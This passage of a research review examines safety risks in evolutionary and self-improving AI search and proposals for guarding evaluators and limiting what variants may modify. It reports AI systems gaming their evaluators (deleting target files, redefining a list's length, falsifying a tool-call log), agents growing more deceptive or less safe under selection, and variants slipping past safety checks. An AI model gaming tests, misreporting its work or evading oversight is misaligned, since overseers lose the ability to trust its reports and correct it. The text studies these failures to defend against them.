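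Similar failures have occurred in many evolutionary systems. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with target files. One candidate deleted the target files, and because of how the test was written, it and all its peers received perfect scores.

Language models have made the hacks more inventive. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure there. One user found that the system had created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". Hacks were still common even when a separate agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started.

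Sometimes the flaw is a missing check. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers evolved programs to decide which parts of a language model's stored context to keep when memory is short. The evaluator never checked that the number of items kept matched the memory budget, and the search found a program that exploited this.

When the evaluator is itself a model, the search can also select for inputs that confuse it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe the answers were. The search drifted towards prompts so strange that they confused the scoring model too, which began to mark safe answers as unsafe. The search then favoured these prompts for further mutation.

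A hack does more damage in an evolving population than in a single program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one cheating solution with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. Its trick then spreads, and the rest of the search is wasted.

### Why a larger search doesn't help

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove in a simple model that a bigger search does not eventually correct a faulty evaluator. Individuals choose between two actions, and the first succeeds with probability $p$. A group grows fastest in the long run if a fraction $p$ of its members choose the first action, because then some of them reproduce whatever happens. But the evaluator targets a different fraction, $\tilde{p}$. In each generation the agent creates $n$ variants, keeps the one closest to $\tilde{p}$ and moves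 its behaviour further toward $\tilde{p}$ by learning.

The agent's behaviour converges to $\tilde{p}$, and a larger $n$ only makes it converge faster. The growth it loses in each generation then settles at

$$\mathcal{R}_p(\tilde{p}) = p\ln\frac{p}{\tilde{p}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tilde{p}},$$

which is above zero whenever the target is wrong.

Lo and Zhao's model also includes a group that already behaves correctly. This group eventually outgrows the misguided one because actual reproduction does not depend on the evaluator, but this can take a very long time. With $p=0.6$, $\tilde{p}=0.55$, one variant per generation and the paper's baseline settings, the agent's shortfall as the evaluator measures it shrinks a hundredfold about every six generations. The population's true shortfall eventually shrinks a hundredfold only about every 450 generations. A laboratory search may not get even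 this slow correction, since it may contain no correctly behaving group and its evaluator usually determines which variants reproduce.

### Safety can decline when the score ignores it

A search can also produce less safe agents without any cheating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, storing memories, making or adopting tools, or reorganising their workflow. The paper calls harmful side effects of this process "misevolution".

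The workflow experiment is the closest to evolutionary search. A system called AFlow started with a single-step workflow for answering coding questions and tried altered workflows for 20 iterations. Shao and colleagues took the one with the best coding score and gave both it and the original 160 requests for malicious code. They gave the same requests to SE-Agent, a coding agent that had spent three rounds on SWE-bench and stored the strategies it learned.

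| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow (AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B): refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Memory (SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B): refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The winning workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at each problem and then combined them. The combining step favored detailed answers, and in one case it selected code that really communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation. Favoring detail presumably helps with ordinary coding problems, which would explain why selection kept this tendency.

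For the retraining experiments, Shao and colleagues tested models trained on tasks the models had generated themselves, including 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All became less safe, even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training of two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. A computer-use agent trained by a related method stopped refusing harmful instructions and lost its ability to avoid phishing sites.

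Memory could cause a more sudden change. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety stayed level until it collapsed at round 60. In the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

The tool experiments covered eight models and 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could make a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The agents were even worse at spotting malicious code hidden in public software projects. Even the best model refused only 7.28% of the time to turn such projects into tools.

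These results support different conclusions. The tool experiments show that agents write and adopt insecure tools, but they have no "before" measurement to show whether the agents got worse. Some of the memory tests used histories that the researchers wrote by hand. In one simulated sales job, the researchers instructed the customer to give high marks only if the agent lied about the product, which selects *for* dishonesty. The SE-Agent comparison can't separate the effect of the stored strategies from the effect of adding text to the prompt. The workflow and retraining results are better evidence that safety can decline when nobody selects against the decline, because their scores measured only performance. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that safety training is shallow and easily worn away.

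*Evolving Deception* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its agents revised their strategies over several generations to win a contest. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48 and its measured density of deception from 0.64 to 0.78. The process strengthened a tendency to deceive that the model already had.

Some evidence points the other way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a lineage of agents that rewrote their own scaffolds and were selected by a numerical grade. The researchers then measured reward hacking on 38 tasks of a kind the grade had never covered. The starting agent hacked on 55% of them, a descendant on 39% and a later descendant on 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The overall fall, from about 21 tasks to 12, is probably more than luck, but the difference between the two descendants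 is only about three tasks. Nobody has identified which rewrites caused the fall.

Selection for performance can make unmeasured behaviour better or worse, so a developer has to test for such changes. Developers could use the design in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), where agents learn only from harmless tasks and researchers test them before and after on harmful instructions that played no part in the learning.

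### Measuring the risk that selection adds

A before-and-after test can show that agents have become less safe, but not whether the selection step is to blame. The language model may have proposed mostly risky changes, or it may have proposed mostly safe ones and the evaluator picked the exceptions. Gong and colleagues offer a measure that separates these cases. For a risk $j$ and a pool of candidate changes in round $t$, the selection-induced risk shift is

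$$\Delta_{\text{sel},j}(t) = \sum_k p_t(k)\, r^{\star}_{j,k} - \sum_k q_t(k)\, r^{\star}_{j,k}.$$

Here $r^{\star}_{j,k}$ is the measured risk of applying candidate $k$, $q_t(k)$ is its weight among the proposals, and $p_t(k)$ is its weight after selection. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the shift is the average risk of what was selected minus the average risk of what was proposed.

In Gong and colleagues' example, two equally weighted proposals have harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, for an average of 0.20. If the evaluator always chooses the second, the selected risk is 0.30, a shift of +0.10 from the average.

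A system can have a shift of zero and still be dangerous. If both proposals had a harmful-action rate of 0.30, selection could not add any risk, but either choice would be dangerous. A developer should report the average risk of the proposals alongside the shift, because a high average should be fixed in the proposer and a high shift in the evaluator.

To use this measure, the developer has to save rejected candidates and record each decision, which many searches don't do. The developer also has to test all the candidates under comparable conditions. With 50 test prompts per candidate and a true harmful-action rate of 0.20, the standard error of each measured rate is nearly six percentage points, so small shifts will show up only in averages over many candidates.

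The measure would need adapting for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Gong and colleagues assume that all candidates modify the same parent, but the machine's archive contains variants with many different parents. One could use each variant's chance of becoming a parent as its weight after selection. One would also have to leave out variants that don't run, since their behaviour can't be measured.

Gong and colleagues also note that the result applies to only one kind of risk and one pool of candidates. It can't explain why risky candidates arose or show that selecting them caused later failures.

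### How quickly a rare trait can spread

Small shifts matter because they compound. Suppose that 1% of variants have an unsafe trait, and that these variants leave 1.5 times as many descendants as the others. Perhaps the trait is a shortcut that raises their scores. If $x_t$ is the share of variants with the trait after $t$ rounds, then

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1.5\,x_t}{1.5\,x_t + (1-x_t)}.$$

Lo and Zhao's model updates the shares of its groups in the same general way, by multiplying each group's share by its growth and dividing by the population's average growth. The ratio of variants with the trait to variants without it grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, so

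$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.5^t = \frac{1.5^t}{99}.$$

The trait reaches half the population when $1.5^t = 99$, or $t = \ln 99/\ln 1.5 \approx 11.3$, so it passes half in the twelfth round.

| Rounds | Share with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 20.6% |
| 11 | 46.6% |
| 12 | 56.7% |
| 16 | 86.9% |

In the first round, the share of unsafe variants rises by half a percentage point. If unsafe variants always cause harm and the others never do, the risk shift for that round is also half a point, which few tests would detect. An alarm set at a shift of five percentage points would first go off in the eighth round, when the share rises from 15% to 21%.

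The calculation assumes that:

- the advantage stays at 1.5 however common the trait becomes
- every descendant inherits the trait, and no other variant acquires it
- each round replaces the whole population
- the population is large enough for luck to even out
- no safety test removes variants with the trait

Changing these assumptions can make a large difference. If a tenth of the descendants lose the trait, it takes 18 rounds to spread to more than half the population. In a population of 100, the initial 1% is a single variant. If the number of descendants per variant follows a Poisson distribution, that variant's line has about a 42% chance of dying out.

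The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't meet the third assumption, because its archive keeps old variants and gains at most one per iteration. Twelve of its iterations therefore amount to far fewer than twelve rounds in this calculation. The numbers better fit a search that replaces a whole generation at a time. They could also describe selection by customers, though each round would take much longer.

Making the trait rarer at the start can slow its spread less than reducing its advantage does. If only 0.1% of variants have the trait at first, it still spreads to more than half the population in 18 rounds. If 1% have it but its advantage is reduced from 1.5 to 1.1, it doesn't reach that point until round 49. Developers who can't prevent every unsafe variant from arising may therefore gain more by making sure unsafe variants don't score better than safe ones.

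## Guarding the evaluator and limiting what the search may change

Whether unsafe variants score better than safe ones depends on the evaluator, so a safety plan has to specify who or what selects variants. It also has to specify which parts of the system the search may rewrite and which kinds of variant it may try.

### Selection by people

Ecoffet and colleagues list several jobs a person could do inside an open-ended search: choosing which variants reproduce, changing the incentives while the search runs, stopping an agent that is causing trouble, or breeding the finished products further. Animal breeding offers some evidence that this can work. Breeders who selected foxes directly for tameness, a trait they could see, got tame foxes within 30 generations. People who intervene in whole ecologies have done worse. Australians released cane toads to solve one problem, but the toads did nothing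 about it and caused havoc elsewhere. Developers are in the fox breeders' position when they pick parents for a visible trait, but closer to that of the people who released the toads when they adjust the conditions of a search and wait.

Involving a person in the search takes time. Sheth and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which evolves programs with a language model and needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A person who spent one minute on each iteration would need about eight years of full-time work. Ecoffet and colleagues point to early experiments in which human input made a search for novelty more efficient, but those experiments did not examine whether it also made the products safer.

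People also judge only what they can see and understand. Reviewers miss more as the products get more complex, and Sheth and colleagues note that language models can learn to produce persuasive but wrong answers that mislead the people grading them. To stretch human attention, they suggest a hierarchy in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors. This saves much work, but the people at the top see only what the cheap monitors flag.

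### Selection by a model of human judgement

In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues proposed testing whether a model trained on human preferences could do the selecting instead. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tried something similar, using a language model to judge what people would find interesting. OMNI chooses training tasks rather than variants, but in both cases people can recognise the quality they want but can't write a formula for it.

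The agents in these experiments trained in simulated worlds with far more tasks than they could practise. A standard method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since it can currently learn from those, but this wastes effort on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI adds a filter by giving the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and using it to classify which of the others are interesting. It then multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 before drawing the next task. In the simulated kitchen, where the possible tasks are endless, the language model proposes the tasks itself.

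| Median of ten runs | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter (a 2D Minecraft): interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (a grid world): tasks learned, out of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (a simulated kitchen): tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the researchers hid the 15 interesting tasks among 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. In both Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did about as well as a version that was given a list of the interesting tasks.

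These results show that a language model can stand in for human judgement when nothing is being optimized to win its approval. The agents were rewarded for completing tasks, never for making a task look interesting. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues warn that if someone trained a task generator to please the model, the model might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. The search for strange prompts failed in much the same way when it ended up confusing its scoring model. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues propose retraining the model on fresh human judgements as often as necessary, which brings back some of the human work that the model was meant to save. An interesting task can also be unsafe, and OMNI's filter did not screen for danger.

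### Fixed tests and overseers that adapt

A fixed test usually takes the fewest resources to run, and a developer can compare its results across the whole run. But if it fails to detect an unsafe shortcut, it will reward that shortcut in every generation, which Gong and colleagues call selection distortion. A fixed test also covers less of what matters as variants start doing things the test's designers did not foresee.

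Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that learn alongside the search and might themselves be open-ended systems. Such an overseer could extend its judgements to new kinds of product and adjust how much uncertainty it tolerates, but the developer would have to pay for and supervise a second adaptive system. The typical failure is evaluator drift, in which the criteria change from one round to the next. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator revised using outputs it previously selected may reinforce its own blind spots. An overseer and a search can also adapt so closely to each other that other dangers go untested.

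Drift is easy to miss because it can look like progress. Suppose a developer replaces the judge midway through a run, and the two judges give these rates of harmful behaviour (the numbers are invented):

| | Variant 10 | Variant 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 20% | 30% |
| New judge | 10% | 15% |

If the developer scored each variant once, with the judge in use at the time, harmful behaviour seems to have fallen from 20% to 15%. Gong and colleagues recommend rescoring saved variants with different versions of the evaluator, which fills in the other two cells. Under either judge, variant 50's harm rate is 50% higher than variant 10's. The apparent improvement came entirely from the new judge, which gives a harm rate half as high for the same behaviour. Rescoring can't show which judge is right, since the old one may have been too strict, so somebody has to check a sample of the cases where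 the two disagree.

Gong and colleagues also advise keeping the evaluator that selects variants separate from the reference used to assess their safety. Using a different model for each does not make them independent, because models trained on similar data may share biases. Most projects would probably do best to use a fixed test for routine selection, have people review the cases it flags and a random sample of the rest, and keep a reference test whose results never affect which variants reproduce.

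### What the search may rewrite

A good evaluator gives little protection if variants can edit it. Gong and colleagues use the term "modification boundary" for a limit that specifies which components a system may change and who can authorise changes to that list. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to alter the security tests or widen its own permissions. Developers can set a similar boundary for information by checking where a memory or a piece of generated data came from before letting it influence later versions. Neither boundary works if the components it restrains can override it.

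Within the boundary, Gong and colleagues want candidates kept separate from the active system until someone has assessed their safety and performance. They also want whatever proposes a change to have no power to approve it. Passing the tests is evidence for approval, but is not enough on its own for a variant to be deployed or given new permissions. A change to the evaluator or the update procedure must be approved by an authority that the change could not modify or replace.

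The Darwin Gödel Machine had some of these protections. It used a sandbox and fixed rules for the archive and for choosing parents. A benchmark scored the agents, so no agent approved its own changes. Zhang and colleagues monitored performance and code changes, kept records that would let them roll back, and found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the main runs.

The largest gap is that no safety test or human reviewer checks new variants before they enter the archive. Monitoring might reveal an unsafe variant later, but by then the variant could already have children. A stronger design would run safety tests on each variant before admitting it and move the failures to a quarantine from which the search can't pick parents. Keeping the failures would also let the developer measure whether selection favours risky candidates.

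These tests should cover the whole variant as well as the latest edit. Gong and colleagues caution that a change can be safe alone but dangerous in combination with others. For example, one edit might let an agent install software, and a later one might remove the step where it asks for confirmation. A reviewer who looked at each edit separately could reasonably approve both.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper is also unclear about what the system could modify. Its safety section confines self-modification to the agent's own Python code, while its ethics statement gives the scope as that code "and evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests. This may just be loose wording. But a variant that could edit the harness might be able to edit its own score, so a safety plan should list the permitted files by name.

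A boundary has to protect everything the evaluator reads. In the separate run on invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions, but the agent's own code wrote the log that those functions read. The hack that altered this log would have failed if the sandbox had recorded the tool calls outside the agent's code.

Zhang and colleagues explain that they kept the archive and parent selection fixed because their computing budget was limited. These limits held, but they were not there for safety, and the researchers suggest letting agents modify this process in future. They also suggest building in an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it. Computing costs have fallen a lot since, so a boundary that exists only to save money may not last. A developer who wants to keep such a boundary for safety should write that reason into the plan.

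### Where the search may go

Developers can also restrict which variants the search tries. Sheth and colleagues suggest confining exploration to the neighbourhood of known safe behaviour, an idea borrowed from reinforcement learning. One way to write this is to let $S$ be the set of behaviours already tested and found safe. The search may then try a variant with behaviour $b$ only if

$$\min_{s \in S} d(b,s) \le \varepsilon,$$

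where $d$ measures how different two behaviours are and $\varepsilon$ is the largest step allowed. If every variant that passes its tests joins $S$, the search can travel a long way in small, tested steps. If $S$ never grows, the search will probably run out of new things to find.

Choosing $d$ is difficult. Differences in code are easy to measure before running a variant, but a tiny edit can change behaviour completely. The limit should therefore depend on behaviour, but measuring that usually requires running the variant, and the limit is supposed to apply before the variant runs. In simple domains, formal methods can sometimes establish in advance which states an agent could reach. For complicated domains, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate novelty and risk, though the limit would then be only as good as those estimates.

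A complexity or novelty budget limits how much a variant may differ from the one before it, or how quickly changes accumulate. Its main benefit is that reviewers can keep up. The Darwin Gödel Machine had something like an informal budget, since each child was supposed to implement a single improvement. Yet the variant with the falsified log was only two modifications from the starting agent. Budgets make big surprises less likely in any one step, but they don't stop small harmful edits or limit how much variants can change over many permitted steps.

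Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for a more ambitious goal, which they call selective discovery. The benchmark uses MAP-Elites, a method that divides possible results into niches and keeps the best result found for each. They suggest borrowing the set-up of an earlier system that evolved images, with a niche for each category an image recogniser could identify. The researcher would give the search lists of wanted and unwanted niches. To succeed, the search must fill the wanted niches with high-scoring results without *ever* finding a high-scoring result for an unwanted one. In a simpler version, a search must find as many new ways of moving a robot as possible without once trying one that makes the robot hit a wall.

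Selective discovery is much harder than filtering. A filter can discard a dangerous result after the search has found it, but selective discovery fails if the search finds it at all. That is the right standard when running the variant could itself do damage, or when the result is dangerous knowledge. The search would have to infer from the niches it has already filled which ones lie nearby. Ecoffet and colleagues hope it could do this by using relationships in meaning between niches. But the archive in open-ended search is useful because good results often descend from unpromising ones. If the only route to a wanted niche runs through an unwanted one, the search has to give up the wanted niche.

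Ecoffet and colleagues describe the benchmark but do not run it, and they leave open what such avoidance would require at a given level of confidence. Even no failures in 300 independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1% per run. The benchmark is also easier than the real problem in one respect, because it supplies both lists in advance, while nobody can list all the unwanted niches of a search whose products they can't foresee. A method that fails on the benchmark is therefore unlikely to work on larger problems, but success would be weaker evidence that a method will work on them.

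### How strong a check has to be

None of these measures will stop every unsafe variant. How many they need to stop depends on how much selection favours the unsafe ones. In the earlier calculation, unsafe variants left 1.5 times as many descendants as safe ones. Now add a check that removes a fraction $c$ of the unsafe variants in each round and leaves the safe ones alone. The ratio of unsafe to safe variants then changes in each round by a factor of

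$$1.5\,(1-c).$$

This is below 1 only if $c$ is greater than one third. For any other advantage $s$, the check has to remove more than $1 - 1/s$.

A check that removes half of the unsafe variants would shrink their ratio to safe variants by a quarter in each round if it caught every kind equally often, but it probably catches some kinds less often than others. Suppose 1% of variants are of an ordinary unsafe kind, which the check removes half the time, and 1 in 10,000 belong to a subtype that it removes only 10% of the time. The subtype then grows 1.35-fold per round relative to the safe variants.

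| Rounds | Ordinary unsafe | Hard-to-detect subtype | All unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 31 | under 0.01% | 52.6% | 52.6% |

The check appears to work for the first eight rounds, as the unsafe share of the population falls by about four fifths. By round 16 that share is higher than at the start, and in round 31 the subtype passes half the population. The number of rejections gives little warning, and a developer who took falling rejections as a sign of safety would be wrong for most of the run. The check rejects about 0.75% of new variants in the first round and only 0.58% in the 21st, although nearly four times as much of the population is unsafe by then.

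The variants in the subtype spread, even if they aren't trying to evade anything, because they have the same advantage as other unsafe variants and the check happens to miss them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this process with antibiotic resistance. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their argument that attempts to control evolving AI will select for the ability to get around the controls unless the controls are completely effective. The calculation supports part of this argument, since whatever the check misses becomes more common among the unsafe variants. But it becomes more common in the whole population only if its advantage outweighs its losses. Both kinds would die out even under a check that removed only 40% of the subtype and half of the rest.

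The comparison also fails if unsafe variants have little or no advantage. If they left only 1.1 times as many descendants as safe ones, removing 10% of them would be enough to make them decline, though very slowly. This is another reason to correct the scores that reward unsafe behaviour as well as strengthening the check.

Resistance also needs a resistant variant to start from. A bacterial infection can contain billions of cells, while a Darwin Gödel Machine run makes 80 variants, so a type that arises once in 10,000 would probably not appear in a run. The small number of variants offers only partial protection, because a language model proposes edits that make sense as code and may find one that defeats a check much sooner than random mutation would.

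The most important difference is that a developer who controls every copy can stop the search, repair the check and restart from an earlier archive, while a doctor can't restore the bacteria a patient had last month. Boudry argues that even if AI systems escape human control, the outcome is likely to be less one-sided than resistance and more like the arms race between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. But defenders can respond only to what they notice, and in the calculation above the rejections stay below their starting level for the first 20 rounds.

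A second check would add almost nothing unless its weaknesses differed from those of the first. In the example, it would have to remove more than about 26% of the hard-to-detect variants that the first check let through.

The usual lesson from resistance management, to contain a population instead of trying to eradicate it, doesn't carry over well to evolutionary search. According to *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, farmers have slowed resistance in pests by using chemicals this way. The paper's analysis suggests that containment could also help some patients but would fail sooner than standard treatment in others. Containment can work because the surviving susceptible organisms compete with the resistant ones. In a search, the safe variants already provide that competition, so a developer would gain little by sparing unsafe variants that the check can detect, and would have more of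 them to worry about.

### Whether speed, novelty and safety conflict

Every measure described so far slows the search, narrows it or costs money. Sheth and colleagues claim more generally that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They define speed as the rate at which a system produces new things, novelty as how original those things are, and safety as keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They say the trade-off arises from the nature of open-ended exploration.

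Sheth and colleagues' example is OpenClaw, the personal agent whose self-edited instructions came up earlier. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its public library of skills grew past 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. They conclude that safety didn't keep up with growth, which seems fair. But one such library can't establish a necessary trade-off, and they don't compare it with a slower-growing or less varied one. Having many skills is also not the same as novelty as they define it.

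The claim also doesn't follow from that definition. The formal conditions for open-endedness concern how well an observer can predict what comes next, and they don't mention speed. It is plausible that all three can't be at their maximum together, since almost any three desirable things compete at the extreme. The claim that improving two *always* worsens the third is much stronger, and it is probably false for a badly designed system. For example, moving the tool-call log out of the agent's reach would have made that experiment safer with hardly any loss of speed or useful novelty. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) asserts a similar trade-off between usefulness and controllability, also without deriving it.

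A narrower version does hold when the capacity for review is fixed. Suppose that reviewers have $C$ hours a week, that the search makes $v$ variants a week, and that each variant takes $r$ hours to review. The share they can review is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{v\,r}\right).$$

Speed raises $v$, and novelty tends to raise $r$, because unfamiliar variants take longer to understand. If reviewers have 40 hours a week and the search produces 80 variants a week that take half an hour each, they can check every variant. If the variants become strange enough to need an hour each, they can check half. If the search also doubles its output, they can check a quarter.

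Suppose further that a review always catches an unsafe variant, and that the advantage is still 1.5. Checking half the variants removes half of the unsafe ones, which is enough to reduce the ratio of unsafe to safe variants each round. If only a quarter are checked, that ratio grows by 12.5% per round. A project could therefore move from adequate to inadequate review by running faster, with no change in its tests or staff. Hiring more reviewers or giving them better tools would make review adequate again, so this trade-off comes from a limited budget and not from open-endedness itself. Automated reviewers would also help, if their blind spots were tolerable.

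Sheth and colleagues would accept more exploration and weaker guarantees in art or games, but want slower, more conservative exploration in drug discovery or medical diagnosis. They ask developers to make this trade-off explicitly, because research projects tend to favour speed and novelty by default.

The main objection is that constraints may destroy what makes open-ended search worth doing. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary societies that want to invent the same technology. In one, scientists follow their curiosity and share everything, including discoveries that would help someone build a weapon. In the other, an agency determines what each scientist works on and may learn, and progress suffers badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know how to get the benefits of the first society without its dangers. In response to the same objection, Sheth and colleagues say they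 are asking for early safety analysis, not broad restrictions, and that finding risks early could prevent heavy-handed regulation later. This answers the charge of excessive caution, but it doesn't show that the constraints they propose would preserve the benefits of open-ended search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that some constraints would severely hamper the search. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two variants that scored worse than their parents, so a rule that every child must improve on its parent would have cut off that lineage. A safety gate would remove only variants that fail safety tests and would keep poor performers that pass. How much it would hamper the search depends on how often the ancestors of good variants would fail those tests, which apparently nobody has measured. A 2026 rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $45, so a small laboratory could afford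 to run the search many times with and without the gate and compare the best agents from each.

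## Testing products that cannot be foreseen

A developer who has secured the evaluator still has to find out whether the resulting variants are safe. Sheth and colleagues argue that no single round of testing can settle this, because open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. They are probably right that one round isn't enough, but their argument needs an extra premise, and whether that premise holds depends partly on how good the tests are.

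### From unpredictable to unsafe

The definition of novelty implies that an observer who stops learning will always meet later results that are harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that produces a stream of scientific discoveries. Some may be harmless, while others might help someone make a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can tell at the start which will appear. A fully open-ended system also lacks the fixed reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives people a reason to expect behaviour that earns a lot of it.

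They then define how a safety certificate can fail. Let $h(A)$ be the harm a result $A$ does, and let $M_t$ be what the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk of a future result is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

and the result counts as acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if there are times $t < t' < t^*$ with

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_{t^*}).$$

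In words, one result passes and a later one does not. But the same observer, frozen at time $t$, rates both results. Read literally, this describes an inspector who approves version 10 in January and already expects, in January, that version 50 will be too dangerous. Such an inspector could simply put an expiry date on the certificate. The more worrying inspector expects version 50 to be safe and is wrong, which would be

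$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \le \epsilon < R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}).$$

Measuring novelty with a frozen observer also makes it sound more alarming than it is. Suppose an observer who has studied the first $t$ results predicts result $T$ with a loss of $T - t$. This system is both novel and learnable. A reviewer who stopped at the start has a loss of 100 on the hundredth result, but one who studies every result as it appears always has a loss of 1 on the next. If the loss were $2T - t$, the system would still be novel and learnable, but even a reviewer who kept up would find each new result harder to predict than the last. The definition allows both systems, so a developer has to measure which one they have.

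A result can also be hard to predict but easy to recognise as harmful. Few people would have guessed that a program evolved to repair software would delete the files it was compared with, but a check that the files still existed would have caught it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's falsified log was harder to recognise as harmful because the edit looked like tidying. A system could also satisfy the definition forever without hurting anyone, for example by composing ever stranger melodies.

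The missing premise is that some later results will be harmful and that the checks in place at the time won't catch them before the damage is done. Sheth and colleagues concede part of the point, saying that their parallel condition for misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone because it also needs a notion of human values. The best support for the premise comes from experiments, such as those in which agents stopped refusing harmful requests while their coding scores rose. The premise is more plausible for a system with access to real accounts than for a coding agent in a sandbox, and most plausible where merely knowing the result is dangerous.

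### Keeping people able to follow the results

Reviewers can recognise harm only in results they at least partly understand, so Hughes and colleagues treat understanding as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. They propose having AI systems explain the products, so that the explanations improve as the products become more complex. They also favour designs that are easy to interpret, or whose purpose includes teaching the people who watch them. Since nobody can read everything in a large archive, they want the system to alert users to unexpected and possibly important results.

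The proposals have not been tested together, and each could go wrong under selection. If variants survive because reviewers find their explanations satisfying, the search may favour persuasive explanations over accurate ones. A system that chooses which surprises to report can miss important ones, so the developer should also draw a random sample.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a system's open-endedness to human observers can be measured by how well people predict what it does. A safety plan could use this measure with little effort by having reviewers study each new variant before its safety tests and write down which tests they expect it to fail. If their forecasts get worse over the run, they understand the system less well than before, even if the variants keep passing.

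The forecasters should include people. Hughes and colleagues note that people have limited memory, so they eventually forget earlier results and stop learning from the sequence, while an AI observer with a larger memory may keep learning for longer. If only AI reviewers made forecasts, the forecasts could stay accurate long after everyone on the project had become unable to follow the results.

### What happens when evolution runs again

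How far ahead anyone can forecast depends partly on how repeatable the search is. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that anything like humans would evolve again if the history of life were replayed. He thought the experiment was impossible, but biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes, which reproduce quickly and can be frozen and revived.

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews this work. The longest experiment began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which had evolved separately for more than 65,000 generations by the time of the review. They evolved alike in many ways. All 12 now grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor, and mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position within the gene.

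After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start and that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. None of the other 11 populations had done this. To find out why, researchers revived frozen ancestors from 16 points in this population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier change had made the ability possible, with no outward sign that it had done so.

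A similar experiment compared two lineages within another of the populations. The lineage that eventually won was *less* fit when the researchers sampled it, but better able to produce large improvements later. A test of current performance would have picked the wrong lineage, and could have done the same with the ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies, covering 17 species, and found that overall fitness is often repeatable, while the traits and genes behind it vary more. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) likewise describes evolution as unpredictable at the level of individual mutations but partly predictable at higher levels. Populations also become less likely to converge the longer they have evolved apart.

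The finding most relevant to safety testing is that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often perform quite differently elsewhere. Two coding agents with the same benchmark score could likewise behave differently when given access to a real email account, so a developer who has tested one shouldn't assume the result applies to the other.

### Repeating and forking a search

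Ecoffet and colleagues cite studies from 1998 and 2004 on the role of chance in digital evolution, but note that these did not look at safety or at recent kinds of open-ended search. To test the role of chance directly, they propose running a search for a fixed time, copying its entire state, letting each copy continue with different random choices, and measuring how far the copies diverge.

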